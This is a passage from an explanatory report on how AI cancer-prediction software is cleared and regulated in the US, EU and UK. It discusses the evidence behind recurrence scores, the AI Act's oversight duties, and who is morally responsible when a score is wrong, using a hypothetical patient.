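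OncLive does not name the predicate. The product builds on TumorSight Viz, which the same company already sold, but that does not necessarily make TumorSight Viz the predicate. The FDA (2025) classified a version of TumorSight Viz as software for managing and processing images. Evidence that such software displays or measures a tumour correctly can't show that a recurrence score is right.

The published evidence for the score is a retrospective study of 2,138 patients from several centres:

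| Category | Patients | Recurrence-free at 5 years | Recurrence-free at 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,815 | 95.5% | 88.9% |
| High risk | 323 | 89.6% | 69.6% |

At any given time, women in the high-risk group were having recurrences at 2.81 times the rate of women in the low-risk group (the hazard ratio). After adjustment for clinical factors, the hazard ratio was 2.18 (confidence interval 1.35 to 3.52). This is better evidence than many radiomics studies provide, because it suggests that the score adds information a tumour board doesn't already have. OncLive reports no comparison with the gene-activity tests that oncologists already use for the same decision.

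"High risk" is relative, since about 90% of the women in that group had no recurrence within five years. Because the low-risk group was much larger, these rates imply that it would have more recurrences, about 82 compared with 34 in the high-risk group, if every patient were followed for five years.

The ten-year figures are less certain. The analysis of years five to ten included only 167 high-risk patients, and the true share who are recurrence-free at ten years could be from 59% to 78%. The patients also represent the milder end of the approved range better than the severe end. Only 7% had tumours larger than 5 centimetres (category cT3), and 85% had no sign of cancer in the lymph nodes before surgery.

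OncLive describes the product's report as having three categories (low, intermediate and high) but gives recurrence rates for only two of them. It also gives estimated ten-year recurrence rates of 6.2% for scores from 0 to 10 and 34.2% for scores from 58 to 100.

### What a clearance file can show

The 28-page public file for ArteraAI Breast details the evidence the FDA has accepted for a similar prediction. The software analyses slides of tissue removed during surgery, together with the patient's age, tumour size and lymph node status. In the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the predicate is ArteraAI Prostate, which the FDA had authorised through the De Novo pathway. Both products predict the spread of a cancer from tissue slides, and the FDA accepted them as substantially equivalent although they are for different cancers.

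The maker still had to provide evidence from breast cancer. It tested the software on past records from 1,271 patients at three US sites. The outcome was distant metastasis, meaning spread to another part of the body.

| Category | Patients | Metastasis within 5 years | Metastasis within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 827 | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| High risk | 444 | 8.7% | 16.6% |

The software clearly separated the patients into groups with different risks. The file has no comparison with a model that uses only age, tumour size and lymph nodes, so a hospital cannot tell how much of the separation comes from the slides. In addition, 81% of the patients came from one site.

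Among white patients, the ten-year risk was 2.8% in the low-risk group and 20.1% in the high-risk group. Among African American patients, it was 3.2% and 6.4%. Only six of the 140 African American patients had a metastasis within ten years, so these figures can't show whether the software works less well for them or the difference is due to chance.

The file also includes a consistency test in which three laboratories each scanned the same 50 tissue samples on five different days, with two models of scanner. With one model, 47 of the samples received the same label in all 15 scans. A sample close to the cut-off was labelled low risk in eight scans and high risk in seven. One laboratory got low risk every time, and another got high risk every time.

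That could change the whole report for a patient near the cut-off. The ten-year risk it gives is the rate among study patients with scores in the same range. This rate was 3.5% just below the cut-off and 13.1% in the range above it, so the same piece of tissue could produce either figure. A hospital that reads the file would know to treat borderline labels with caution.

### What clearance does not show

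Neither the ArteraAI file nor the published TumorSight study shows that women live longer if their doctors use the score. Researchers would need to randomly assign patients to have their treatment decided with or without the score, then compare their outcomes. The ArteraAI file also contains no test of whether doctors made better decisions with the score.

A clearance also doesn't show who benefits from chemotherapy. In the ArteraAI study, high-risk patients who had received chemotherapy had a 17.0% ten-year risk of metastasis, compared with 12.4% for those who had received only hormone treatment. Doctors usually give chemotherapy to patients whose cancer already looks more dangerous, so this difference isn't evidence that chemotherapy made things worse. For the same reason, a retrospective study like this one can't show that chemotherapy would help Ruth.

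Randomised evidence is rare among AI devices of all kinds. Only six of the 691 public summaries that Lin and colleagues reviewed reported a randomised trial. Evidence without a randomised trial can still be adequate for some purposes. Checking that software measures a tumour accurately does not require a survival trial, but a score that leads to chemotherapy has much larger consequences.

Besides the 113 recalls mentioned earlier, Lin and colleagues found 489 reports of adverse events after clearance, involving 36 of the 691 devices. Of these reports, 458 concerned malfunctions, 30 injuries and one a death. A report does not prove that the device caused the harm. In the analysis of 950 devices that Abulibdeh and colleagues cite, 60 devices had a total of 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement.

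The low numbers are only slightly reassuring. A doctor will probably report software that displays the wrong patient's scan, because the fault is obvious. If a program fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, the cancer may be found two years later in another hospital, where nobody connects it with the software. Doctors are even less likely to report an inflated recurrence score, because a patient who stays well after needless chemotherapy looks like a success.

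### Generative AI

Most of the devices discussed so far give limited output, such as a mark or a score. A generative model can answer open-ended questions in words and may answer the same question differently on another day. MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate such devices. The paper contains 26 questions and does not set policy.

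The FDA proposes to judge risk on two axes, according to Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*. One is what the software does, with four levels:

- It gives information without directing any action, for instance by summarising Ruth's records for the tumour board.
- It directs an action, for instance by recommending chemotherapy.
- It takes an action under a professional's supervision, for instance by ordering another scan.
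- It acts with full autonomy, for instance by clearing a mammogram that no radiologist will read.

The other axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A confusing summary of a clinic's opening hours and a summary that leaves out Ruth's heart disease are both at the first level of activity, but leaving out the heart disease could lead to a dangerous choice of drug.

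Covington identifies two large gaps in this scheme. The FDA does not explain which generative functions are devices, or how the two axes correspond to classes I, II and III. So a developer could place its product on the chart and still not know what evidence it needs.

The FDA is considering a "competency" assessment to test software before release, modelled loosely on how doctors train and qualify. The first part, benchmarking, would use standard tests of clinical knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour. The second part, clinical confirmation, would examine how the software performs in realistic conditions. Lenz lists possible methods, including past patient data, simulated patients, clinician review of its answers, shadow mode and prospective studies.

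Lenz thinks these are mostly new names for testing that device makers already do. She also points out that the paper does not explain how a maker should set the pass mark when outputs vary. Another weakness of the comparison with doctors is that a change of scanner usually harms radiologists' performance less than software's, so a good benchmark would need images from many hospitals as well as difficult questions.

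Doctors also have their competence checked after they qualify, and the FDA is considering something similar for software. Possible methods include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for a decline in performance. In return, the agency might accept more uncertainty before release. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested this exchange before but has been reluctant to put it into practice, and that some of the monitoring may require new legal powers.

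The trade makes more sense for advice about biopsies, which can soon be checked against pathology results, than for ten-year predictions. Thousands of women could act on wrong ten-year scores before monitoring revealed the error.

The FDA holds that a device maker must evaluate its finished product even when the product is built on another company's general-purpose model. The agency asks how contracts and technical controls could help the maker detect changes to the underlying model. The model's developer, which knows most about it, could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file that device makers could cite with permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that device makers would still have to show that their products are safe and effective. The device maker would therefore be responsible for changes to the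 model that it might not be able to see.

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments, with competing advice on how to regulate these devices, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. For earlier kinds of AI, much of the FDA's policy emerged from decisions on individual products before the guidance was ready.

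## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom regulate the same software?

To sell a recurrence predictor in the European Union, a maker needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), even if the FDA has already cleared the software. The MDR, which has applied since May 2021, treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis, prediction or prognosis in individual patients. Software that only stores or transmits patient records is not a device. The MDR has no equivalent of the US exception for software when a doctor can review the basis for its recommendations. A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs for Ruth from her typed diagnosis may therefore escape FDA regulation but would normally be a device in the EU.

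### Classes based on harm

The MDR has four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of rising risk. Rule 11, which covers software, starts from the harm that a decision based on the output could cause:

- Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs to class IIa.
- If those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, it belongs to class IIb.
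- If they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration, it belongs to class III.
- Software that monitors processes in the body has its own rule (class IIa or IIb), and all other software is class I.

A missed cancer can kill, so a literal reading would put almost all cancer software in class III. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national regulators, reads the rule less strictly. Its guidance considers both how serious the patient's condition is and how much the output contributes to the decision:

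| What the output does | Critical condition | Serious condition | Other condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses or treats | III | IIb | IIa |
| Drives the next step in care | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Informs in a general way | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The guidance is not binding, and it leaves room for argument about which cell a product belongs in. Three cancer tools show how much:

| Tool | What a wrong output could do | Likely class |
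|---|---|---|
| Outlines organs for radiotherapy | Send radiation into the heart or lungs | IIb |
| Detects lung nodules on CT | Leave a cancer unnoticed, or lead to a needless biopsy | IIa or IIb |
| Predicts recurrence from an MRI scan | Lead a woman to skip chemotherapy she needs, or have chemotherapy she doesn't | IIb, with a case for IIa or III |

A clinician checks and corrects the outlines before treatment, which is an argument for a lower class. But the outlines help determine where the radiation goes, and a separate MDR rule puts software that directly influences radiotherapy equipment in class IIb. When two rules apply, the stricter one determines the class.

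The nodule detector is harder to classify because, under the guidance, detecting a disease counts as diagnosis, while identifying early signs of a disease counts as driving the next step. A mark on a lung scan could count as either. The recurrence predictor's class depends mainly on whether early breast cancer is a critical condition or only a serious one. A maker that wanted a lower class would stress that Ruth's doctors have weeks to decide and plenty of other information.

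None of the three tools could plausibly be in class I. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the broad wording of Rule 11 has often put software in class IIa or IIb, higher than its makers expected. The class matters because the maker of an ordinary class I device can declare for itself that the device meets the rules, while software in any higher class needs a notified body.

### What a notified body checks

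A notified body is an independent organisation that national authorities have approved to check devices before they go on sale. The maker chooses and pays the notified body, which audits the maker's quality system. This system covers how the company designs, tests and updates its software and how it handles complaints. The notified body also examines the product's technical file, which includes the risk analysis, test results and instructions.

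The notified body examines the file for every class III device but can examine a sample of files for classes IIa and IIb, so a company with several similar IIb tools might get a certificate that covers all of them after a full review of only one. Certificates last up to five years, during which the notified body audits the maker at least once a year and makes at least one unannounced visit.

The file must include a clinical evaluation, which for software has three parts. The maker of Ruth's recurrence predictor would have to show that the features the software measures on an MRI scan are related to recurrence, that it calculates the score accurately and reliably from the scans it is meant to handle, and that the score predicts recurrence in the patients for whom the maker intends it.

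The maker can use its own studies, published research or data from an equivalent device as clinical evidence. Studies of old scans can be enough for a class IIb tool, while a class III device normally needs a clinical investigation, a study that follows patients under a plan agreed beforehand. Neither class automatically requires a trial showing that patients live longer when doctors use the score. The maker must keep collecting clinical data after launch, which gives it a reason to check whether the predicted risks match what happens to patients.

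The MDR requires a public summary of clinical performance only for class III and implantable devices, so a class IIb recurrence predictor could reach hospitals without one. In the United States, the FDA would publish a summary of its decision. This difference helps explain why Fehr's team found so little public information about CE-marked radiology products.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems. Most AI devices fall into that category, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU laws listed in the first part of the Act's Annex I, which include the MDR, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. All three cancer tools in the table meet both conditions, while a self-certified class I device may not.

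A maker that successfully argues that its software is class I under Rule 11 therefore avoids review by a notified body and usually the duties for high-risk AI as well.

Article 13 requires the maker to give the hospital instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients and information about its training data. The instructions must also help users interpret the output. These requirements nearly match what a hospital needs to know about Ruth's tool, and unlike the American model card rule, they are not limited to software that comes with a records system. The maker does not have to publish the instructions, so a hospital comparing products before purchase may still have to ask for them.

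Article 14, on human oversight, requires the maker to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. The article also names automation bias, the problem that Dratsch, Taib and their colleagues measured in mammography, and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it.

But being aware of automation bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. In the chest X-ray research described earlier, clinicians followed wrong advice even after a warning that the system was unreliable. Article 14 sets no limit on how often users may follow wrong output, and it doesn't explicitly require an experiment with clinicians. A maker might try to comply with a paragraph in the manual and a short training video. A technical standard could require more, such as a reader study that includes cases the software gets wrong.

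Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. Ruth's hospital would have to:

- use the tool according to its instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls, such as the MRI scans, suits the tool's purpose;
- monitor the tool, and stop using it and inform the maker if it appears to create a risk;
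- keep the automatic logs that it controls for at least six months;
- tell its staff before it introduces the system at work.

This is new, because the MDR mainly covers makers and sellers. A radiologist would be able to cite the provision when asking for time to check outputs or the authority to switch off a failing tool. But six months of logs is short for cancer prediction. If Ruth relapses in year eight, the record of how the tool reached its score may be gone unless other rules on medical records require the hospital to keep it.

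Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but only if the system is listed in a different annex, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Ruth's recurrence predictor is high-risk because it is a medical device, so this duty doesn't apply to it.

### The delay to August 2028

These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In June 2026 the EU postponed them by a year in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Parliament adopted on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are in place first, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* confirms that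 the new date, August 2, 2028, applies to most AI-enabled medical devices.

The amendments contain no exemption for medical devices, whereas makers of AI machinery now have to comply only with their own sector's safety rules. The medical device industry had campaigned for similar treatment, and on March 26 a large majority in Parliament voted for it (Medical Device Network). A first round of final negotiations failed on April 28. The deal reached in May adopted the position of the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and both laws continued to apply to devices in parallel. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, describes this outcome with some regret.

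Manufacturers did get two concessions. First, the Commission gains the power to limit particular AI Act requirements where the MDR already imposes equivalent ones, though Taylor Wessing points out that manufacturers must meet both sets of rules until the Commission uses this power. Second, the amendments narrow the definition of a safety component, so that AI which only assists users or optimises performance no longer automatically counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health. This could help the manufacturer of a scanner with a minor AI feature, but it is little use to the manufacturer of a recurrence predictor, because the AI is the whole product.

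### Should device law absorb the AI duties?

A separate reform reopens the question that the omnibus seemed to settle. On December 16, 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the MDR and the related regulation on laboratory tests in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). One article would also move both laws from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I.

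The high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, but they apply to products in Section B only if the Commission adds them through further legislation under the product law. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that without such legislation, the duties do not apply to medical devices at all. No draft of that legislation existed when the firm wrote.

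The reform would also rewrite Rule 11, and lawyers disagree about its effect. Gleiss Lutz reads the new rule as generally starting software in class I and moving it up as the risk increases. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* concludes that almost all device software would still be in class IIa or higher. Both can be right if software formally starts in class I but the exceptions move nearly all of it into higher classes. The digital industry association Bitkom fears a similar outcome, and its *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026) calls for a rule that is genuinely based on risk and does not systematically push software into higher classes. Cancer software is unlikely to benefit much, since cancer is a serious condition under any reading of the rule. The change would matter more for wellness or rehabilitation apps.

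By early December 2026, both the European Parliament and the Council had moved towards the Commission's plan. Parliament's public health committee voted on December 3 to keep most of the Commission's text, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection organisations, objected to fewer independent checks and to exemptions from the AI Act.

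The Council agreed its position on December 8, having been divided over the details in June. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report, recorded that several governments supported a single framework for AI devices, while some wanted to strengthen the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements in device law. Governments also questioned several of the extra powers the Commission wanted for changing the regulation later. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* criticises the December position for weaker AI safety requirements and fewer independent checks. If that description is right, the governments that insisted on parallel rules in May had changed their position considerably by December.

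The reform is not yet law. The full Parliament was expected to vote on it in early 2027, after which Parliament and the Council must agree on a final text.

### Duplication or protection?

Industry's main argument is duplication. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of a company that makes AI pathology software for detecting cancer. The company already has to prove clinical validity under device law, monitor the product after launch and manage its safety throughout its life. MedTech Europe argues that a separate procedure for the AI part would repeat that work without adding any meaningful check for patients.

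The example is fair about the maker's testing, since much of what the AI Act requires on risk management, accuracy and documentation overlaps with what a notified body already examines. But the Act makes the AI requirements part of the same notified body assessment and lets makers combine the paperwork. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, makes this point in arguing that the AI Act should continue to apply and that further guidance would be enough.

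The duplication argument also doesn't hold for Article 26, because device law contains little on how hospitals should oversee AI. The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2026) asks lawmakers to state explicitly that future AI rules under the MDR must cover human oversight and deployers' duties. It rejects the Commission's wording, which would only require those rules to take the AI Act's requirements into account, because this would allow the Commission to lower the requirements. It also wants the move to Section B delayed until the new rules are in force.

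That last demand seems hard to refuse. If the move came first, a tool like Ruth's would still be labelled high-risk but would lose the duties that come with the label. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned of this during the omnibus negotiations. Supporters of the move can reply that patients would lose no protection they have today, because the MDR would still apply in full and the AI duties haven't started yet. An expert interviewed by Medical Device Network welcomed the idea of a single framework but expected a "disorderly transition" before its benefits arrived.

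The other dispute is about how often to check products after they go on sale. MedTech Europe (2026) wants to replace five-yearly certificate renewal with certificates that don't expire and periodic reviews based on risk. The TÜV-Verband has lobbied against abolishing renewal, according to the German parliament's Lobbyregister (*Überarbeitung der Medizinprodukteverordnung MDR 2017/745/EU*, 2026). It also opposed the Commission's plan to largely end unannounced audits, and suggests instead lighter and cheaper checks for makers with a proven record of quality. The Council seems to have kept part of the old system, since Pharma Deutschland complains in *MDR-Reform* about a remaining duty to recertify.

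Makers pay for the checks, and several TÜV organisations earn income from them as notified bodies, so both have money at stake. Imaging software needs a review sooner than five years after a scanner update, although five years is too short to test a ten-year prediction. A risk-based review could come sooner than five years for a tool that changes often, but only if the law defines what triggers it. Unannounced audits are harder to replace, because a company can prepare its records for a visit it knows about.

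### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 govern devices. They follow the older EU directives, written when most medical software ran inside a machine, and contain nothing like Rule 11, so much standalone software is in class I. If a recurrence predictor is also in class I, which is possible, its maker could assess the product itself and register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Devices in higher classes need assessment by an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body. Northern Ireland follows EU device law, so the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* covers the Commission's reform.

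Great Britain also accepts devices with a CE mark, so the 2002 rules are less lax in practice than they look. A company that wants to sell in both Germany and England has to satisfy a notified body anyway. Legislation in 2023 set an end date of June 2030 for accepting devices that meet the MDR, but the government has since proposed to accept them indefinitely. The 2002 rules are weakest for software sold only in Great Britain, which does not need a CE mark.

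The UK government said in 2022 that it would close this gap with new software classes based on the same international framework as the EU guidance. This would move many products out of class I. It first tightened the rules for products already on sale. Since June 2025, makers have had to monitor their devices in Great Britain more actively and report serious incidents faster.

In 2024 the MHRA opened the AI Airlock, a programme in which makers and regulators test difficult products together before settled rules exist. One project in the first group used a language model to write the concluding section of radiology reports. Another was a system for monitoring AI tools in hospitals, which is directly relevant to drift. A second group of seven technologies, including cancer diagnostics, followed in autumn 2025. Taking part does not authorise a product for sale. The programme is valuable for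 what the MHRA learns about evidence and monitoring, but the few makers who volunteer may be more careful than average.

The MHRA also set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025, with Alastair Denniston, an eye specialist and researcher, as chair. From December 2025 to early February 2026 it took evidence from the public on whether the present rules are adequate, how to keep patients safe as AI products change, and how to divide responsibility among regulators, companies, health organisations and individual clinicians. Its remit was to recommend a new framework to the MHRA in 2026. The commission can only advise, so any new legal duty would have to come from the government and Parliament.

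A mark that allows a product to be sold doesn't mean the NHS should buy it. In 2023, NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, allowed the use of nine products that outline organs for radiotherapy while hospitals gathered more evidence, provided that a trained professional reviewed every outline. But it recommended more research before routine use of software that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays of patients referred by their GPs. The difference makes sense because a clinician can see and correct a bad outline, but may never learn that the X-ray software missed a cancer.

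### One recurrence predictor under three regimes

The table follows a tool like Ruth's.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it is a device | It analyses a medical image | Its maker intends it for prognosis | Its maker intends it for a medical purpose |
| Likely class | II | IIb | Possibly I under the 2002 regulations, higher under the planned ones |
| Who checks it before sale | The FDA | A notified body | The maker if class I, otherwise an approved body, or a notified body if it has a CE mark |
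| Main test | Substantial equivalence to an existing device, or a De Novo request | Safety, performance and a clinical evaluation | Safety, performance and a clinical evaluation, under older rules |
| Trial showing that patients live longer | Not normally required | Not normally required | Not normally required |
| Public account of the evidence | FDA summary, often incomplete | None required for class IIb | None required |
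| Planned updates | The FDA can authorise them in advance | The notified body must approve significant changes | The approved body must approve significant changes, if one is involved |
| Specific AI duties for the maker | Mostly through device review | AI Act from August 2028, unless the reform removes them | No separate AI law |
| Duties for the hospital | No general federal duty to oversee the tool | Article 26 from August 2028, unless the reform removes it | In England, an NHS safety standard that requires a risk assessment |

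## Who is morally answerable for the decision, and what is the patient owed?

An FDA clearance or a CE mark allows Ruth's hospital to use the recurrence predictor, but neither settles who owes her an answer if the score was wrong. Suppose the outlining program had counted some healthy tissue as tumour. With a correct outline, the predictor would have given a risk of 8% instead of 20%, and the board would have advised against chemotherapy. Ruth had the chemotherapy, and it left her fingers permanently numb.

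Asking who is responsible for the numbness could mean asking who caused it, who is to blame for it, who has to explain it, or who has to repair it.

Many people contributed to the decision, including the developers who trained the program, the managers who bought it, the radiologist who didn't correct the outline and the oncologist who prescribed the drugs. But on most accounts, a person is to blame only if they knew or should have known what might happen, and could have done something about it.

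A person can owe an explanation without being to blame. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, uses two examples from other philosophers. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but he owes the family an apology and an account of what happened, because drivers have a duty to guard against hitting people. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody could have expected there owes neither, because there is no duty to guard against vases behind doors. Doctors have a duty to protect their patients, so Ruth's oncologist, like the driver, owes her an account even if everyone was careful.

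Repair doesn't depend on blame either. A hospital, an insurer or a public fund can pay for Ruth's care without anyone having done wrong.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines break the usual link between using a machine and being responsible for what it does. Normally, the manual describes what the machine will do. An operator who follows the manual is in control and takes responsibility for the result. If the machine doesn't behave as described, the manufacturer is responsible.

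A learning machine gets its rules from training, and they may keep changing after it is sold. The programmer can't read them in the network's weights, and the operator can't predict the output from a manual. Blame requires control, and Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be fairly blamed for them.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in needle biopsies, for use where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. A false alarm can do a patient serious emotional and financial harm, but Matthias thinks the programmer has done the best anyone could. Having a senior pathologist verify every result would defeat the program's purpose.

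The example partly undermines the argument. The designers chose to accept more false alarms, so they knew some patients would get one, though not which. Matthias replies, in a footnote about lifts, that a statistic is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but knowing the error rate is enough to create some duties. If a tool is wrong for 25 of every 1,000 patients, the maker and the hospital can warn people, arrange a second check and set money aside for those 25 before anyone knows who they are.

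Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. With a locked tool like ArteraAI Breast, a hospital can test the same program it will use for its patients and find out how often it fails and for whom.

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) uses an invented case to defend the idea of a responsibility gap. A radiologist thinks a tumour may be malignant, but software with a better record classifies it as benign with high confidence. The radiologist, who may have been wrong in earlier disagreements with the software, defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because treatment came too late.

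Some philosophers reply that nobody did anything wrong in such a case, because every test misses some cancers and following a well-validated tool can be good practice. Lang and colleagues object that this assumes current medical standards are morally good enough. The reply is also incomplete, because even if nobody is to blame, the family will want to know why there was no biopsy, and someone has to tell them.

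Others reply that people made the decisions that led to the death when they built the tool, bought it and chose to follow it. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci holds that whoever delegates a task stays responsible for the result. Lang and colleagues answer that contributing to an outcome is different from being to blame for it. They also find it strange to put all the blame on the radiologist just because software can't be blamed.

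This second reply works better when there is a particular choice that someone should have made differently. The radiologist may have made such a choice. If a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the probability of cancer is above about 3%, as in the earlier example, the radiologist should probably have recommended one even while believing the software was right. The mistake was to treat the software's answer as settling what to do. A hospital that skipped local testing or a maker that hid a known weakness would also have made an identifiable bad choice.

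Lang and colleagues propose assigning duties in advance. Clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies would each voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms that are not strictly their fault. Their duties would include anticipating where a tool's errors will fall and explaining its results to patients. The proposal is weak because it is voluntary, and a company that declines may lose nothing. A hospital could address this by writing the duties into the purchase contract.

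### When the nearest person takes the blame

People may blame someone even when nobody deserves it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over the system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

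One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, and managers had left a recurring fault unrepaired. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane manually. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems.

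A radiologist who reads CT or MRI scans with software may be in a similar position, partly because time is short. *The effects of changes in utilization* reports that radiologists at one institution went from reading 2.9 images a minute in 1999 to 16.1 in 2010, or one every three to four seconds. A later estimate, in AuntMinnie's *Is it medical negligence to interpret an image quickly?*, is 1.1 seconds per image, or 0.86 seconds after allowing for phone calls, breaks and consultations. At 0.86 seconds per image, a 300-image CT takes a little over four minutes. If the software marks three spots and the radiologist spends 20 seconds on each, checking them takes almost a quarter of that time.

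Elish also describes a case from cancer care in which the operators did not become the crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to massive overdoses in six known accidents. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish gives several reasons. Months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about the accidents. The technicians could learn of a malfunction only from patients who felt pain. And the machine had failed to work as designed.

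People are more likely to blame the radiologist for a missed tumour than they would be if the case resembled the Therac-25 accidents. The tumour may be visible on the old scan once everyone knows where to look, and a tool that misses one cancer in ten is working as designed if its maker stated that miss rate.

The comparison with the pilots is limited, though, because radiologists have the image in front of them and the training to read it. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers working without the software found most of the cancers it had missed. A radiologist who had time to look and did not may deserve some blame. If the hospital set a pace that left no time to look, it deserves most of the blame.

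Ruth's oncologist can't check the score against the scan, and so has even less control than a radiologist. But few people are likely to blame the oncologist for a wrong score, because probably no one will ever discover the error.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about British clinicians in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*. These clinicians may only be able to accept or replace a recommendation, yet they remain accountable for the result. The paper suggests that software could show the likely results of each treatment instead of recommending one, which would leave more of the decision to the clinician and patient. This would help with many treatment tools, but it would not have helped Ruth's oncologist much, because her tool already gives a prediction rather than a recommendation.

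### Three ways to divide responsibility

| | Clinician alone | Shared by role | Maker first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Controls the decision, but not the software | Each party answers for what it controls | Controls the software, but not the hospital's scans or staff |
| Knowledge | Knows the patient, but rarely the test data | Each party must pass on what it knows | Knows the test data, but not the patient |
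| Incentives | Clinicians may avoid good tools, and the maker has less reason to fix bad ones | Each party has a reason to do its own part, and to blame the others | The maker tests more, and the hospital may check less |
| Who answers to the patient | A doctor she has met | Possibly nobody, unless the hospital names someone | A company she has never dealt with |

The fairest way to assign blame is to divide it by role. The maker of Ruth's tool would answer for testing it and disclosing its limits. The hospital would answer for choosing the tool, checking it locally and giving staff enough time. The clinicians would answer for checking the outline and judging whether the score suited Ruth. Cano Abadía and Goisauf find broad support for this approach in the research on AI in radiology, including calls to define the division of labour for each tool and to log who did what.

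If Ruth asks what went wrong, each party might refer her to another. The simplest arrangement for explanations is therefore close to the one in the first column. One named doctor answers to Ruth, and the hospital and maker have to give that doctor the information needed. The doctor could answer to her without accepting all the blame.

Ruth shouldn't have to wait for a remedy while experts decide whether the outline, the scanner or the software was at fault. The hospital could help her first, then recover the cost from the maker if the software was faulty. The law may not work this way, but it is a reasonable moral standard because the hospital, not Ruth, chose the tool.

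Patients also seem to want hospitals and physicians to take responsibility. Cano Abadía and Goisauf cite a survey in which men having prostate MRI held hospitals most responsible, followed by radiologists and then developers. In a Belgian study, *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026), patients consistently placed responsibility on physicians. One said there "has to be a physician behind it". The physicians worried about answering for software they could not modify or audit.

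### What doctors think

The most detailed survey of oncologists is Hantel, Walsh and colleagues' *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They sent questionnaires to a random sample of US oncologists between November 2022 and July 2023, and 204 replied (52.7% of those reached). More than half of the respondents had no training in AI.

| View | Share of oncologists |
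|---|---|
| Developers should be responsible for medico-legal problems from AI | 90.7% |
| Physicians should share that responsibility | 47.1% |
| Hospitals should share it | 43.1% |
| Oncologists must be able to explain a treatment-decision model | 84.8% |
| Patients must also be able to explain it | 23.0% |
| Oncologists should protect patients from biased AI | 76.5% |
| Confident of judging how representative a model's data are | 27.9% |
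| Patients should consent to AI in treatment decisions | 81.4% |
| Patients should consent to AI in diagnosis | 56.4% |

Most of these oncologists accepted a duty to protect patients from bias, but few felt able to fulfil it. Hantel and colleagues also asked what they would do if an FDA-approved tool chose a different drug regimen from the one they had planned. The most common answer, from 36.8%, was to present both options and let the patient decide. That respects the patient's choice, but it can leave the patient to settle a disagreement that the oncologist can't resolve and the patient knows less about. Compared with other oncologists, those at academic centres had about three times the odds of choosing the tool's regimen over their own.

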